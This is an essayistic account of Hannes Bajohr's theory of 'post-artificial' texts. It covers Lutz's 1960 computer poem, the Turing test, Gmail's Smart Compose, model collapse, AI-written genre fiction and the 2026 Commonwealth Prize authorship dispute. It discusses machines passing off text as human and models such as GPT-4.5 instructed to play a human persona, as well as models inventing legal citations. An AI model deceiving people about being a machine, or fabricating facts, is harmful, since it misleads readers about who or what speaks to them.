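# Hannes Bajohr on "post-artificial" texts and how machine writing changes what readers expect

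## A computer poem of 1960 and the assumption that a human wrote it

Hannes Bajohr, born in Berlin in 1984, is a German literary scholar who also writes literature with computers. He teaches German at the University of California, Berkeley. HSLU (2024), a university in Lucerne, listed among his works a novel, *(Berlin, Miami)*, which he wrote with a large language model he had trained himself. A large language model is a program that can write because it has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Since 2022 Bajohr has argued that such programs change readers as well as writers. In his account, readers have always assumed that a human wrote an unknown text, machine writing makes them doubt this, and the doubt may eventually give way to indifference. He calls text that people read with such indifference "post-artificial".

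Bajohr first made the argument on 8 December 2022 in the Walter Höllerer Lecture at the Technical University of Berlin, about a week after ChatGPT gave the general public easy access to a large language model. The German essay followed in March 2023 in *Sprache im technischen Zeitalter* ("language in the technical age"), the journal that Höllerer, a professor of literature, had founded in 1961. In the same month Bajohr published an English version, *Artificial and Post-Artificial Texts* (2023), as a working paper at the University of Basel. He then revised it substantially for the journal *Poetics Today*, which published it in June 2024 as *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (2024). The publisher's announcement, Suhrkamp's *Post-Artificial Literature* (2024), describes a planned 160-page book with the German title *Postartifizielle Literatur*, but the rights listing, Frankfurt Rights'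 *Postartifizielle Literatur*, has no edition under that title, and there is no sign that the book has come out.

### Bense's two kinds of poetry

Bajohr takes his basic distinction from "On Natural and Artificial Poetry", a 1962 essay by Max Bense, a philosopher and physicist in Stuttgart. Bense distinguished poetic texts by how they come about. For him, natural poetry needs a "personal poetic consciousness", meaning somebody who has experiences, feelings and memories, and so has a world before the writing starts and can put it into words. An "ego relation" ties such a text to its speaker, since people are always the ones talking, whatever they talk about. A "world aspect" ties it to its subject. If a poet writes that a church is narrow, then somebody finds it narrow, and there is a church, real or imagined, of which this is true.

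Artificial poetry has neither tie. It comes from carrying out a rule, and any meaning its words have is accidental and exists only for a human reader. Gendolla, in *No Preexistent World*, quotes Bense as saying that natural poetry has an "intentional beginning" and artificial poetry only a "material origin". One can then describe only how often words occur, how they are distributed, and how much entropy the text has (roughly, how unpredictable its sequence of signs is).

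Bense wanted to know what one could still say about the beauty of a text after setting aside meaning, connotation and reference, and he thought a text without them was the better object for an exact science. His "information aesthetics", which built on Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's mathematical theory of communication, considered only measurable properties. He therefore regarded a meaningless text as "pure, absolute poetry". He compared it to numbers, since its words serve as material and carry no message to interpret.

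Coppola (2025), in *Das Künstliche dichten*, objects that Bajohr's German essay of 2023, in its use of Bense, treats artificial poetry as wholly cut off from any consciousness. Bense went on to say that the two kinds of poetry were ideal types and that probably only approximations to them exist; a human poet who handles metre very precisely is already writing somewhat artificially. Nor does artificial poetry have to come from a machine. Bense's own collection of 1961, *Bestandteile des Vorüber*, mixes machine-made passages with his own, and he wrote in the afterword that many of the texts consciously imitated what a machine can do. In one of them he copies out sentences from a computer program and then continues in the same manner, and Coppola cannot tell whether the later lines are leftover output or Bense's imitation. Coppola is right about the history, but this does little to weaken Bajohr's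 argument, because in 2024 Bajohr too calls the distinction one between ideal types, a tool for noticing something. If anything, Coppola's example helps him, since it shows human and machine writing mixed on the page as early as 1961.

### Lutz's program and the poet "electronus"

The sentences that Bense copied came from Theo Lutz, a Stuttgart student who worked with him. In 1959 Lutz programmed the university's Zuse Z22 mainframe to write what he called stochastic texts, whose words are chosen at random. As Lutz (1959) explains in *Stochastische Texte*, the machine stored sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives from Franz Kafka's novel *The Castle*. It calculated a new number from a starting number and used some of its digits as a random number to look up a noun, which was stored with a code for its grammatical gender. It used a second random number to pick "a", "every", "no" or "not every",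 in the form that agreed with the noun. It then printed "is", chose an adjective at random, and chose a link to the next sentence, which was a full stop five times in eight and "and", "or" or "therefore" once in eight each.

The output reads like this: "NOT EVERY GUEST IS ANGRY. A CHURCH IS NARROW." The second sentence refers to no real church and expresses no one's opinion. The scheme allows 1,024 different sentences and about 4.2 million pairs of them. The machine produced about fifty pairs, and Lutz printed thirty-five. He also saw that one could give each combination of noun and adjective a probability, print only the likelier ones, and raise the probability of those that made sense. The machine would then, as he put it, have "learned" in a certain way.

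None of this revealed much about readers, because they were told how the texts were made and didn't have to guess. Lutz published the texts in Bense's magazine *augenblick*, inside an essay that explained them. Christopher Strachey, whose program had composed love letters on a computer in Manchester in 1952, had done the same. Bernhart and Richter (2021) recount in *Frühe digitale Poesie* that he printed two of the letters in an article on whether machines think.

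In December 1960 Lutz published a computer poem, this time without explaining how it was made. He had replaced the program's Kafka vocabulary with Christmas words and titled the result "and no angel is beautiful". It appeared among the miscellaneous items on page 3 of a youth magazine, *Ja und Nein* ("Yes and No"), and the only hint of its origin was the poet's name, "electronus". In its next issue, the magazine revealed that a computer had written the poem. It printed a photograph of the Z22 as "the author" and a second poem "in the poet's handwriting", a teleprinter sheet that included the line "not every kiss is green".

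Lutz also printed letters from readers who had written in before they were told that a computer had written the poem, and Bajohr quotes several. One reader suggested that the magazine think again before publishing such modern poets. Another was delighted with "Finally, something modern!" A third admitted to not understanding the poem but liked it anyway, because "one has the impression that there is something behind it". Only one reader recognised it as a computer poem, and that reader congratulated the magazine on its boldness. Lutz was himself the magazine's editor-in-chief, as Bernhart and Richter report.

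Bajohr is interested in an assumption shared by the writers of the hostile and the friendly letters. They disagree about whether the poet is any good, but they all take for granted that there is one. He calls this the standard expectation of unknown texts: at a minimum, readers assume that a text "was written by a human who wants to say something". Nobody had reason to notice this assumption until there was an alternative to human writing. Bajohr adds that it may be limited to modernity, and that readers fall back on it unless they have extra information that lets them recognise a text as artificial.

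The letters are weak evidence. There are only a handful, and they appeared in a magazine run by the man who had played the trick. People who write to editors are not typical readers, and anyone who sees a poem in a magazine is likely to assume that somebody sent it in. But the letters are enough to support Bajohr's modest claim that people who had no warning could take a text with no speaker and no subject for a poet's work.

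### Human, intention, author

In the 2024 article Bajohr takes the standard expectation apart into two elements and an occasional third:

- The text has a human originator, or several.
- The text expresses a will to communicate some meaning, which may include a reference to the world.
- In some cases the text belongs under the name of an author, which organises how people attribute it and pass it on.

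The last element comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw the "author" less as a person than as a function that some texts have and others lack.

Bajohr's examples show that the elements can occur separately, although they usually occur together and are easy to mistake for one thing. Someone writing in a Dionysian frenzy is the human originator of a text but has no settled intention to communicate. Believers attribute both the intention behind a holy book and its authorship to a god, although a human usually wrote the words down. And someone can intend a text without being its author in Foucault's sense, which involves more than having meant the words.

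Bajohr's 2023 wording is simpler. He writes that readers assume unknown texts "come from a human being who wants to say something", without the later list of elements, and he often uses "human authorship" where he uses "human origin" in 2024. In a footnote to the working paper, he concedes that he deliberately uses "authorship" in a reduced sense, to mean whoever caused the text to exist. The 2024 wording is better because many texts, such as street signs, have a human writer but no author. A theory that treats the two as the same cannot describe what happens when readers stop assuming one but still assume the other.

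### Deception, and disappointment in both directions

Bajohr thinks that Lutz's joke contains the founding idea of artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think, since he saw no reliable way to measure intelligence directly, and proposed a test instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The computer may lie and bluff, since its answers only need to sound human. Bajohr concludes that the essence of AI is "to pass off artificial texts as natural ones". The attempt would be pointless if people did not already expect a human behind a text.

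Bajohr calls this strong deception, meaning communication by a machine that works only as long as the user believes a human is speaking. He objects that it rewards secrecy, because the illusion improves the more the system knows about its users and the less they know about it. He also objects that it keeps readers' expectations from changing. Readers can mistake artificial text for natural text only if the two remain distinct, and they feel cheated when they learn the truth. Bajohr uses a German pun to describe this, in which *Täuschung* (deception) turns into *Enttäuschung* (disappointment).

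The parallel with Lutz is imperfect because Turing's judge knows that one of the two correspondents is a machine and is trying to identify it, whereas the readers of *Ja und Nein* suspected nothing. The test can show that machine text passes as human even when the reader is suspicious, which is harder than fooling unsuspecting readers, but it does not show what people assume when nobody has warned them.

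Bajohr's account of the Turing test is factually out of date. In both the 2023 and 2024 versions, he writes that no computer has passed because none has "really, completely, and permanently" convinced enough people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with a single partner, human or machine. Participants took OpenAI's model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, actual humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and has to choose between them. Judges chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose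 Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, with no clear difference from the humans. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 21%.

Machines have now passed the Turing test in its standard form, and Turing's own prediction in 1950 was about five minutes of questioning. One can still object that five minutes is too short to show that a machine has passed "permanently". The result contradicts one of Bajohr's sentences but doesn't undermine his reading of the test. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that style and social or emotional cues mattered more to the judges than intelligence in the traditional sense, which is close to Bajohr's point that the test measures an appearance.

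Readers can also be disappointed to learn that a human wrote what they took for a machine's text. Around 2011 a Twitter account called @horse_ebooks, apparently a broken advertising bot, became popular for posting fragments such as "Everything happens so much". Its followers enjoyed finding sense in something that nobody had meant. In September 2013 it emerged that a group of artists had been writing the posts by hand, in imitation of a faulty bot. The British newspaper the *Independent* announced in capitals that "A REAL HUMAN BEING" was behind the account. Bajohr says the sentences then seemed to lose their value, though they had not changed. The artists had done roughly what Bense did in 1961, except that Bense said so in his afterword. For Bajohr, this reverse case confirms that being human is central to what readers expect. It certainly shows that people care where a text comes from.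 It is weaker support for a human *default*, because the followers already believed that a bot was writing the posts and were disappointed to find they were wrong.

It also does not settle a dispute about whether the expectation has to involve a human at all. In her 2021 book *Reading Computer-Generated Texts*, Leah Henrickson describes a "hermeneutic contract" in which the reader presumes that somebody or something intends to communicate. As Bajohr presents it, this contract requires intent but not a human. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles also ties authorship to intent and is willing to grant both to computers. If they are right, his first element is unnecessary.

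In 2023 Bajohr only noted that his idea was very similar to Henrickson's, except that he took the presumed writer to be specifically human. By 2024 he had a fuller reply, arguing that intent alone is a very low bar for counting as a social agent. The only agents in any strong sense that we know are humans, who have many other qualities besides intent. Something can make a difference in the world without people accepting it as a partner in conversation. He adds that readers often credit a text with intent because it seems human, rather than taking it to be human because it seems to have intent. The results of Jones and Bergen at least fit this last point, since the systems that did well were playing a human character.

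Still, Bajohr's main cases cannot decide the matter. The readers of "electronus" assumed both a human and an intention, and the followers of @horse_ebooks, who had assumed neither, learned of both on the same day. Separating the two would require looking at people who know they are dealing with a machine and still treat its words as meant.

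## An email program that finishes sentences, and the path from doubt to indifference

In *The Next Word*, an article for the *New Yorker*, the journalist Seabrook (2019) describes writing an email to his son. He had typed "I am p" and was about to go on with "pleased" when Gmail suggested "proud of you" instead, in grey letters. He thought that he didn't say this often enough, so he pressed Tab to accept it. Then the back of his neck prickled. He found it creepy that "the machine was more thoughtful than I was".

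Google introduced the feature, called Smart Compose, in May 2018. It calculates which words are most likely to come next. As its manager explained to Seabrook, it recalculates after every new word, using everything in the email so far and circumstances such as the day of the week. After "Have a", it is more likely to suggest "good weekend" on a Friday than on a Tuesday. Google had trained it on a year's worth of messages from Gmail users. It suggested "proud of you" because those words were likely to come next, and the calculation did not involve Seabrook's feelings about his son.

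Bajohr uses the episode to explain what the media scholar Simone Natale calls banal deception, which means treating a machine's words as meant while knowing that they are not. People who use Apple's voice assistant Siri know that it has no inner life, but they have to address it more or less as they would a person to get it to do what they want. Unlike strong deception, which collapses when the user learns the truth, banal deception works with the user's full knowledge. In terms of Bajohr's three elements, users drop the author, act on the intention, and at most pretend that there is a human.

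So people can treat words as meant, at least as a pretence, without believing in a human speaker, and this gives Henrickson's position some support. Bajohr's other example, the dialog box that reads "Do you want to save your changes?", is weaker because a human programmer presumably wrote that sentence and wanted users to answer it.

Bajohr thinks the as-if attitude is hard to keep up because it requires people to hold a belief and its opposite at the same time, and because better machine-written sentences give a stronger impression of a mind behind them. In his reading, Seabrook's pretence failed for a moment when a statistical program made him wonder whether he was a good father. Bajohr's extreme case is Blake Lemoine, whom Google fired after he claimed in 2022 that its chat system LaMDA was conscious and had asked to be considered a person with rights.

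In a footnote, Bajohr says that Seabrook missed the more obvious explanation, that other users had expressed fatherly feelings often enough for the machine to reproduce them. But Seabrook did think of this, since he writes that "proud of you" must be what most fathers in his state say to their sons. If anything, the correction helps Bajohr, because Seabrook understood where the phrase came from and still felt outdone by it. But he never doubted its origin, because he had watched it appear in grey. When the pretence slips in this way, people move towards believing that a machine has a mind, as Lemoine did. Doubt about whether a human wrote a text is different, and it arises for the person who receives the email.

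Seabrook has a better example of that doubt. Gmail also offered ready-made replies, and he had once clicked "Got it!" to answer his editor's detailed comments on an article. He felt a little guilty, as though he had sent a fake personal note. A few days later he sent the editor a long email and received "Got it!" in return. "Really?" he writes. The words were ordinary, and he presumably suspected them because he had sent the same ones himself without meaning them.

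His experience matters because convincing text does not produce doubt by itself. In his 2023 version, Bajohr quotes a warning about machine translation that the computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek gave in 1961: "the aesthetic impression of the result puts all doubts to sleep". Readers become suspicious of a fluent sentence only if they know that machines write such sentences and expect to come across them.

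### Routine text, truth and truthfulness

Bajohr expects the amount of machine-written text to have this effect. He distinguishes marked text, such as a novel, which people read as somebody's work, from unmarked text, such as a street sign, which they read without thinking of a writer. Language models are most useful for unmarked text, because the most probable wording is usually the wording the task requires. Marketing departments use them for product pages, social media posts and blogs that nobody is supposed to read closely, where sounding like every other text is an advantage. Companies can also pay for access to a model and build it into their own software, so the word processors and email programs people already use produce machine-written sentences.

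In March 2023, the literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum warned that the result could be a "textpocalypse", a flood of text that feeds on itself until nobody can communicate reliably in any digital setting. Bajohr adopts this warning without estimating how much published text machines write. His argument doesn't need an exact figure, but it does depend on where the text appears. Millions of generated product descriptions might not make anyone suspicious of a letter from a friend, but a much smaller amount of unlabelled machine text spread over many kinds of writing could.

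Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's director of research, told Seabrook in 2019 that a piece of writing had until then been "like a certificate that a human was involved in it". That certificate loses its value as soon as a machine can forge it, even if hardly anyone uses the machine. The volume of machine-written text reminds readers of this every day.

To explain why the loss is serious, Bajohr turns to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers make certain claims by speaking in earnest. One is a claim to truth, that what they say is correct. Another is a claim to truthfulness, that they mean it. Even readers who decide that an article is wrong tend to assume that its writer believed it, and people have to learn to read critically because of this basic trust.

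Machine-written text threatens both claims. Bajohr's main example of the threat to truth is Galactica, a model that Meta trained on millions of scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopaedias to help people write academic texts. Its essays had the format and tone of scientific writing but contained nonsense, and Meta withdrew it after three days in November 2022. He also mentions a Manhattan lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief written by ChatGPT that cited nonexistent cases.

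These are failures of early systems, and more accurate models can repair much of the damage to truth. But greater accuracy doesn't make a model truthful. If a model believes nothing, as Bajohr assumes, a better one only produces more correct sentences that nobody believes. Only a person can make the claim that the machine could not, by reading its draft, agreeing with it and sending it under their own name, as Seabrook did when he pressed Tab.

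### Blending, the Last Model and the Ouroboros

If readers can no longer rely on the distinction between natural and artificial text, they may enter what Bajohr calls a post-artificial phase. He uses "post-artificial" to describe both texts that mix human and machine writing so thoroughly that nobody can separate them, and readers who no longer assume anything about where a text came from. He is mainly concerned with the readers.

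A text can be post-artificial in one sense but not the other. Seabrook's message to his son fits the first sense because one sentence has two sources, but his son may well have read it as entirely his father's work. Conversely, a reader can be wholly indifferent to the origin of a bus timetable that one person typed by hand.

Blending is a matter of degree. Bajohr grants that no text was ever purely natural, because every writing tool since the quill has left traces in what people write. No text is purely artificial either, because a machine would have to decide for itself that the text was ready to publish. The blending now goes further than it used to, and it also affects the words that people still choose themselves. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* reports an experiment in which people wrote more succinctly when a system suggested words to them.

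Bajohr takes blending to its limit in a thought experiment. Developers have improved language models by training them on more and more text, and he imagines that one day they train a model on all the text there is. He calls this the Last Model. Everything it writes derives from everything people have written, and no fresh human language remains for later models, which have to learn from text that earlier models produced. Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas named this loop after the Ouroboros, the snake that bites its own tail.

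According to Bajohr, the models then deteriorate, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called "model collapse" in 2023. He adds that the models' language becomes a norm for humans, because it is built into every tool they write with. A new word or an odd piece of grammar would be so rare in the training data that it would average out and leave almost no trace in later models.

These consequences do not fit together very well. A collapsed model writes badly, and people are unlikely to accept bad writing as their standard, so language would freeze in the way Bajohr describes only if the models kept working. Developers can also avoid collapse in principle by keeping the older human text and adding new material to it, since people will still be writing after the Last Model is finished. The levelling of style is the more plausible worry, because it could happen without a Last Model or a collapse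 if many people accept the most likely suggestion many times a day. Bajohr calls the scenario deliberately exaggerated.

Bajohr also distinguishes "post-artificial" from "post-digital". In his account, "post-digital" mainly concerns the difference between digital and analogue technology, while "post-artificial" concerns whether a human or a machine produced something, whatever the technology. For example, a poem that someone writes on a laptop is digital but natural, whereas Lutz's Christmas poem was artificial even though it reached its readers as ink on paper.

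The literary scholar Eva Geulen goes further, suggesting that the idea of the artificial is losing its meaning. In *Annual Theme 2025/26*, her editorial for the Berlin research centre ZfL, she argues that artificial things are now so common that they no longer stand out as artificial, because nothing is left to contrast them with. In everyday life, she writes, "we no longer care" whether we speak and text ourselves or our devices do it for us. This is close to Bajohr's second sense, though she is describing people who send messages. Seabrook clicked "Got it!" easily enough but then minded receiving it, which shows that the same person can feel differently as a sender and as a recipient.

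### The argument for indifference

Bajohr's case that readers will stop asking can be set out in four steps:

1. Once machines can write as people do, a reader can question the origin of any text.
2. No certificate, law or technical check can remove the doubt.
3. People cannot live with a doubt permanently.
4. They therefore give up the question that caused it, and attend only to what the text says.

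The first step is sound if it concerns only what readers *can* question. Seabrook's exchange with his editor shows how little it takes to prompt such questions.

For the second step, Bajohr considers two remedies. One is a seal such as Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which documents the technology used to make a digital file. The other is a legal duty of disclosure, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when he wrote. He answers the idea of a seal with a line from Hegel, "one bare assurance is worth just as much as another", and says of the legal duty that laws do not abolish crime. He adds that people can always get around technical checks, and that reliable detection may be impossible in principle.

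All this shows that certainty is impossible, but readers rarely had it before. A letter could always have been a forgery or the work of a secretary, and people relied on it because both were unlikely. Hegel's line also applies only to *bare* assurances. An assurance from a newspaper that would lose subscribers if it lied is more credible than one from an anonymous website.

Bajohr moved some way towards this view in the discussion after a talk in January 2025, according to a machine-made transcript that Lana (2025) circulated. Asked whether people might come to trust language models, he said that Wikipedia was distrusted at first but earned trust through elaborate rules for checking what it published. He doubted that language models could do the same. But he conceded that his argument about a doubt that nobody can extinguish was "made from extremes", and that people would probably find some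 "modus operandi".

The third step rests on an idea Bajohr takes from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, that humans have an interest in establishing normality. They want to reduce complexity and uncertainty "to tolerable levels", as Bajohr puts it. Some uncertainty can therefore remain. People put up indefinitely with not knowing whether a product review is honest or a caller is a fraudster, and they develop habits for dealing with it. By Bajohr's wording, doubt about machine writing only has to shrink until it stops getting in the way. In March 2025, the announcement of another talk by Bajohr still included the claim that the state of doubt "cannot be permanent".

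The last step is the weakest, because indifference is only one way to get rid of a doubt. Readers could instead assume that a machine wrote any unknown text until they learn otherwise. This would be a new standard expectation, as settled as the old one, and readers would still care who or what wrote the text. They could also stop asking about individual texts and rely on people or institutions that vouch for them. Geulen (ZfL) proposes asking whether something makes itself known or conceals itself, instead of whether it is artificial. A reader who asks that will accept machine writing when it is declared and object when it is hidden.

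European law has moved towards relying on someone to vouch for a text. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin from August 2026. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Legislators thus accepted a responsible person in place of a human writer. They also left most private and commercial correspondence outside this duty.

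Readers also have a practical reason to keep asking, because they want to know what is worth their time. Lana, an Italian scholar familiar with research on identifying authors by their style, wrote in May 2025 that software probably could not tell machine text from human text even in principle. He still wanted a way to filter out what he called "non-texts" without reading them first, a wish he described as understandable even if nobody could fulfil it. Lana is only one reader, and he has a professional interest in the question, but he fully accepts Bajohr's second step and has not become indifferent.

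Bajohr qualifies the argument in several ways. Indifference follows only if regulation and technical measures fail, and even then he calls it only "not unlikely". In his conclusion, he says that he has entered highly speculative territory and is analysing tendencies by looking at their extremes. He does not think post-artificial texts must be bad.

One of his spoken remarks changes the argument more than any of these. A listener at the January talk pointed out that small children do not care who wrote a story as long as it works. Bajohr replied, in Lana's transcript, that children never had the question, whereas post-artificial reading is "kind of a giving up". But somebody who has given up on a question may still want the answer, so a resigned reader might be upset to learn that a machine wrote the text, while a truly indifferent one would not care.

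### A weather forecast, a lawyer's letter and a love letter

Bajohr's own examples give different results under this test. One is the weather forecast on a news site, which he says is already practically authorless. Under the old expectation, readers assume that a person wrote it, if they think about it at all. A doubtful reader might wonder whether a program did. Under the third expectation, readers assume nothing, and Bajohr is right that hardly anything changes. Few people would mind being told that a program wrote the forecast, though they would still want to know that the figures came from a competent weather service.

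The forecast also shows that readers can become indifferent without first finding doubt unbearable, since most of them never asked who or what wrote it. Bajohr expects blog entries, information brochures, discussions of Netflix series and even whole newspaper articles to become unmarked in the same way. If they do, habit seems a more likely cause than exhaustion from doubt.

A client who receives a lawyer's letter about their own case starts by assuming that a lawyer has thought about the matter and believes what the letter says. A doubtful client wonders whether anyone has thought about it. Complete indifference would be foolish, as the Manhattan brief shows. The client may not care who chose the words, since lawyers have long used standard forms and assistants, but has good reason to care whether a lawyer checked them and will answer for any mistakes. A signature or a phone call can settle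 that doubt, even if the client never learns how much of the letter came from a machine.

A love letter is the hardest text to read with indifference to who wrote it. Its recipient assumes that a particular person felt something and tried to put it into words. A recipient who begins to doubt how the letter was written may question both the feeling and the effort. Reading it in a post-artificial way would mean attending to what it says and ignoring who wrote it, but it mostly says that the writer loves the recipient, so ignoring the writer would leave very little to read.

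Seabrook's email belongs in the same category as the love letters. He asked himself afterwards which part of "I am proud of you" was human and which part was machine. His son could reasonably care more about whether his father meant it, and Seabrook did mean it, although he had been about to write something else.

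## Novels and literary prizes, where readers still ask who wrote the text

Bajohr expects literature to be the last kind of writing whose readers stop caring who wrote it, because it is the most strongly marked. Readers assume that someone has worked out every detail of a novel, and they associate it with an author's name as well as with a human being. He doubts that sixty years of literary theory about the "death of the author" have changed this much.

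Bajohr's evidence is the outrage that follows when people learn that a machine made a work of art. In 2016 an AI-generated text reached the second round of a Japanese literary prize, and the public reacted with scorn. In 2022 an entrant in a digital art competition admitted that an image generator had made his picture, and people accused him of fraud. The competition allowed digital tools, but his critics still expected the art to come from a human.

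### Genre fiction and the forty-nine minutes

Bajohr makes an exception for genre fiction, which he thinks will become post-artificial first. A genre consists largely of elements that recur from book to book, which suits programs that favour the most likely wording. His example is Jennifer Lepp, who writes fantasy novels under the name Leanne Leeds and finishes one every forty-nine days. She uses Sudowrite, which is built on OpenAI's GPT models and can continue dialogue, add descriptions, rewrite paragraphs and comment on drafts. In 2024 Bajohr thought the technology "not yet mature enough to generate entire novels", but he saw no reason why a novel should not soon take forty-nine minutes instead of forty-nine days.

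In early 2026, a romance writer with the pen name Coral Hart told the *New York Times* that she could produce a novel in about 45 minutes and had published 200 of them in 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market*. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* adds that she used models such as Anthropic's Claude and earned a six-figure sum. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* objects that both writers in the newspaper's report also sell courses on writing romances with AI, which gives them a reason to make it look quick and profitable. Her income may not be typical, but models can now write whole novels. The Decoder notes that they are still weak at the emotional depth and slow-burning tension that romance readers want most.

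Romance readers may still care whether a person wrote the book. Hart deliberately conceals her use of AI. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a press that publishes only AI-generated novels and declares this on their Amazon pages, told the newspaper, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine". Such sales depend on the old standard expectation that a text has a human writer. In a survey of more than 1,200 authors by the book-promotion service BookBub, about a third used generative AI for plotting or writing, mostly without telling their readers. So human and machine writing are already mixing in genre fiction, while many of its readers still seem to expect a human writer.

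The British monthly *Take a Break Fiction Feast* comes closer to what Bajohr had in mind. He expected authors' names to survive as brands that stand for a proven style, as with some book series written by committee. Brooker (2026), in *Take a Break fiction magazine pauses commissions and starts using AI*, reports that the magazine has stopped commissioning stories and that its editors now use AI tools for those they produce in house. The detection program Pangram classified the stories credited to the in-house team as entirely AI-generated. A team credit never told readers much about who wrote a story, so they lose little information if AI wrote it. The magazine's sales would be a better test of Bajohr's forecast than Hart's income, provided that readers know the team uses AI.

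### The dispute over "The Serpent in the Grove"

Readers of prize fiction have reacted very differently. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation in London announced the five regional winners of its short story prize, which judges had chosen from 7,806 entries. The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the story is about a poor farmer who becomes obsessed with a young woman and plans to murder his wife by tricking her into falling into a well. The judge for the region called the story's language "precise yet richly evocative".

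Within days, people on social media were posting sentences from the story as proof that a machine had written it. One that critics found baffling was "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". In his September 2026 essay *Wen kümmert’s, wer nicht spricht?* (roughly, "Who cares who isn't speaking?"), the literary scholar Johannes Franzen lists the other signs they pointed to: crooked images, constant repetition and sentences built in threes. He ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 100% generated. According to Scroll.in, a Pangram researcher said that three of the five winning stories seemed to be partly or wholly AI-generated, and that no winner from before 2025 did. These scores are a detector's estimates, and nobody has established that a machine wrote any of the stories.

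RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) reports that Nazir told the *Observer* that because of health conditions he writes by speech-to-text, "followed by minimal keyboard editing". On the prize's website he traces the story to his childhood, when he walked to school past rum shops full of cane workers.

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine's editors have no say in choosing the stories, and that *Granta* had asked Claude about this one. The chatbot replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but picked out a few passages as too oddly specific for a model to have written unprompted. Rausing thought that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", that the accusations might themselves reflect AI bias, and that "perhaps we never will know". The dispute went viral only after this statement, according to *AI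 controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize* (Gibbs and Coto, 2026).

The foundation at first relied on the writers' word. Its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that it did not run entries through AI checkers because they were unpublished and the writers had not consented. Until a reliable method existed, the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust". A month later, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation had questioned all five regional winners about how they worked and had examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", and on 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner. *Granta* had published the winners since 2012, as Kejera (2026) recalls in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*,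 but it has now ended all partnerships in which it has no editorial control.

In almost the reverse of the 1960 case, when readers of "electronus" took a machine's text for a poet's, Nazir's critics suspected a machine behind a story that its author says he wrote. Readers have therefore begun to doubt the origin of the kind of text that Bajohr considers slowest to change. This is compatible with his forecast, which concerns the later shift from doubt to indifference. But it suggests that doubt depends on how much readers care about a text's origin as well as on how much machine writing is in circulation. If so, the readers with the strongest doubts are also the least likely to stop asking who wrote a text.

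The accusers, the author, the foundation and *Granta* all treated the question of who wrote the story as important. This is partly because entrants have to confirm that a story is their own original work, so a prize would have to investigate even if its readers didn't care.

The foundation made its decision by examining how the story was written, and another jury has since done the same. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the *Atlantic* cast doubt on the winner of this year's Caine Prize for African Writing, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, after Pangram flagged almost all of his story. He denied using AI. Investigators spent a month examining his drafts and their timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. In September, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, dropped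 a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, although he too denies using AI.

The drafts gave the Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize enough evidence to decide. Drafts do not remove all doubt, since someone could fake them, and Kundizeza says some people still hold the Pangram result against him.

NPR observes that all the authors accused in these scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls this racism. If she is right, readers assume a human writer more readily for some names than for others. Bajohr describes a single standard expectation that readers bring to texts, which doesn't account for this difference.

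### False authors before AI

The main point of Franzen's essay is that suspicion about authors is much older than language models. In 1987 the feminist publisher Virago brought out *Down the Road, Worlds Away*, a collection of stories by Rahila Khan. When it emerged that Khan was a white male clergyman named Toby Forward, Virago withdrew the book and pulped the copies. Forward complained in the *London Review of Books* that if the stories were good, it shouldn't matter who wrote them. Franzen replies that Forward must have known it did matter, because he chose the name to exploit what he himself called a gap in the market.

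Franzen thinks the affair shows that readers treat authorship as both irrelevant and highly significant. Who wrote a text may not affect them while they read it, yet they feel deeply cheated when the claimed authorship proves false. He also thinks that a "paranoia" about fraud has long marked modern literary life, and that AI has changed its character.

This makes Bajohr's forecast less likely for literature of this kind. Khan's stories had a human writer who meant something by them, so they met the minimum that Bajohr thinks readers expect. Only the author's claimed identity was false, and that was enough to destroy the book. Readers who stopped asking whether a human wrote a story could still want to know which human did, and they can't learn that without also learning whether a human wrote it. The argument is weaker for books whose readers never cared much about the author, such as romances,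 where a pen name is no reason to pulp a book.

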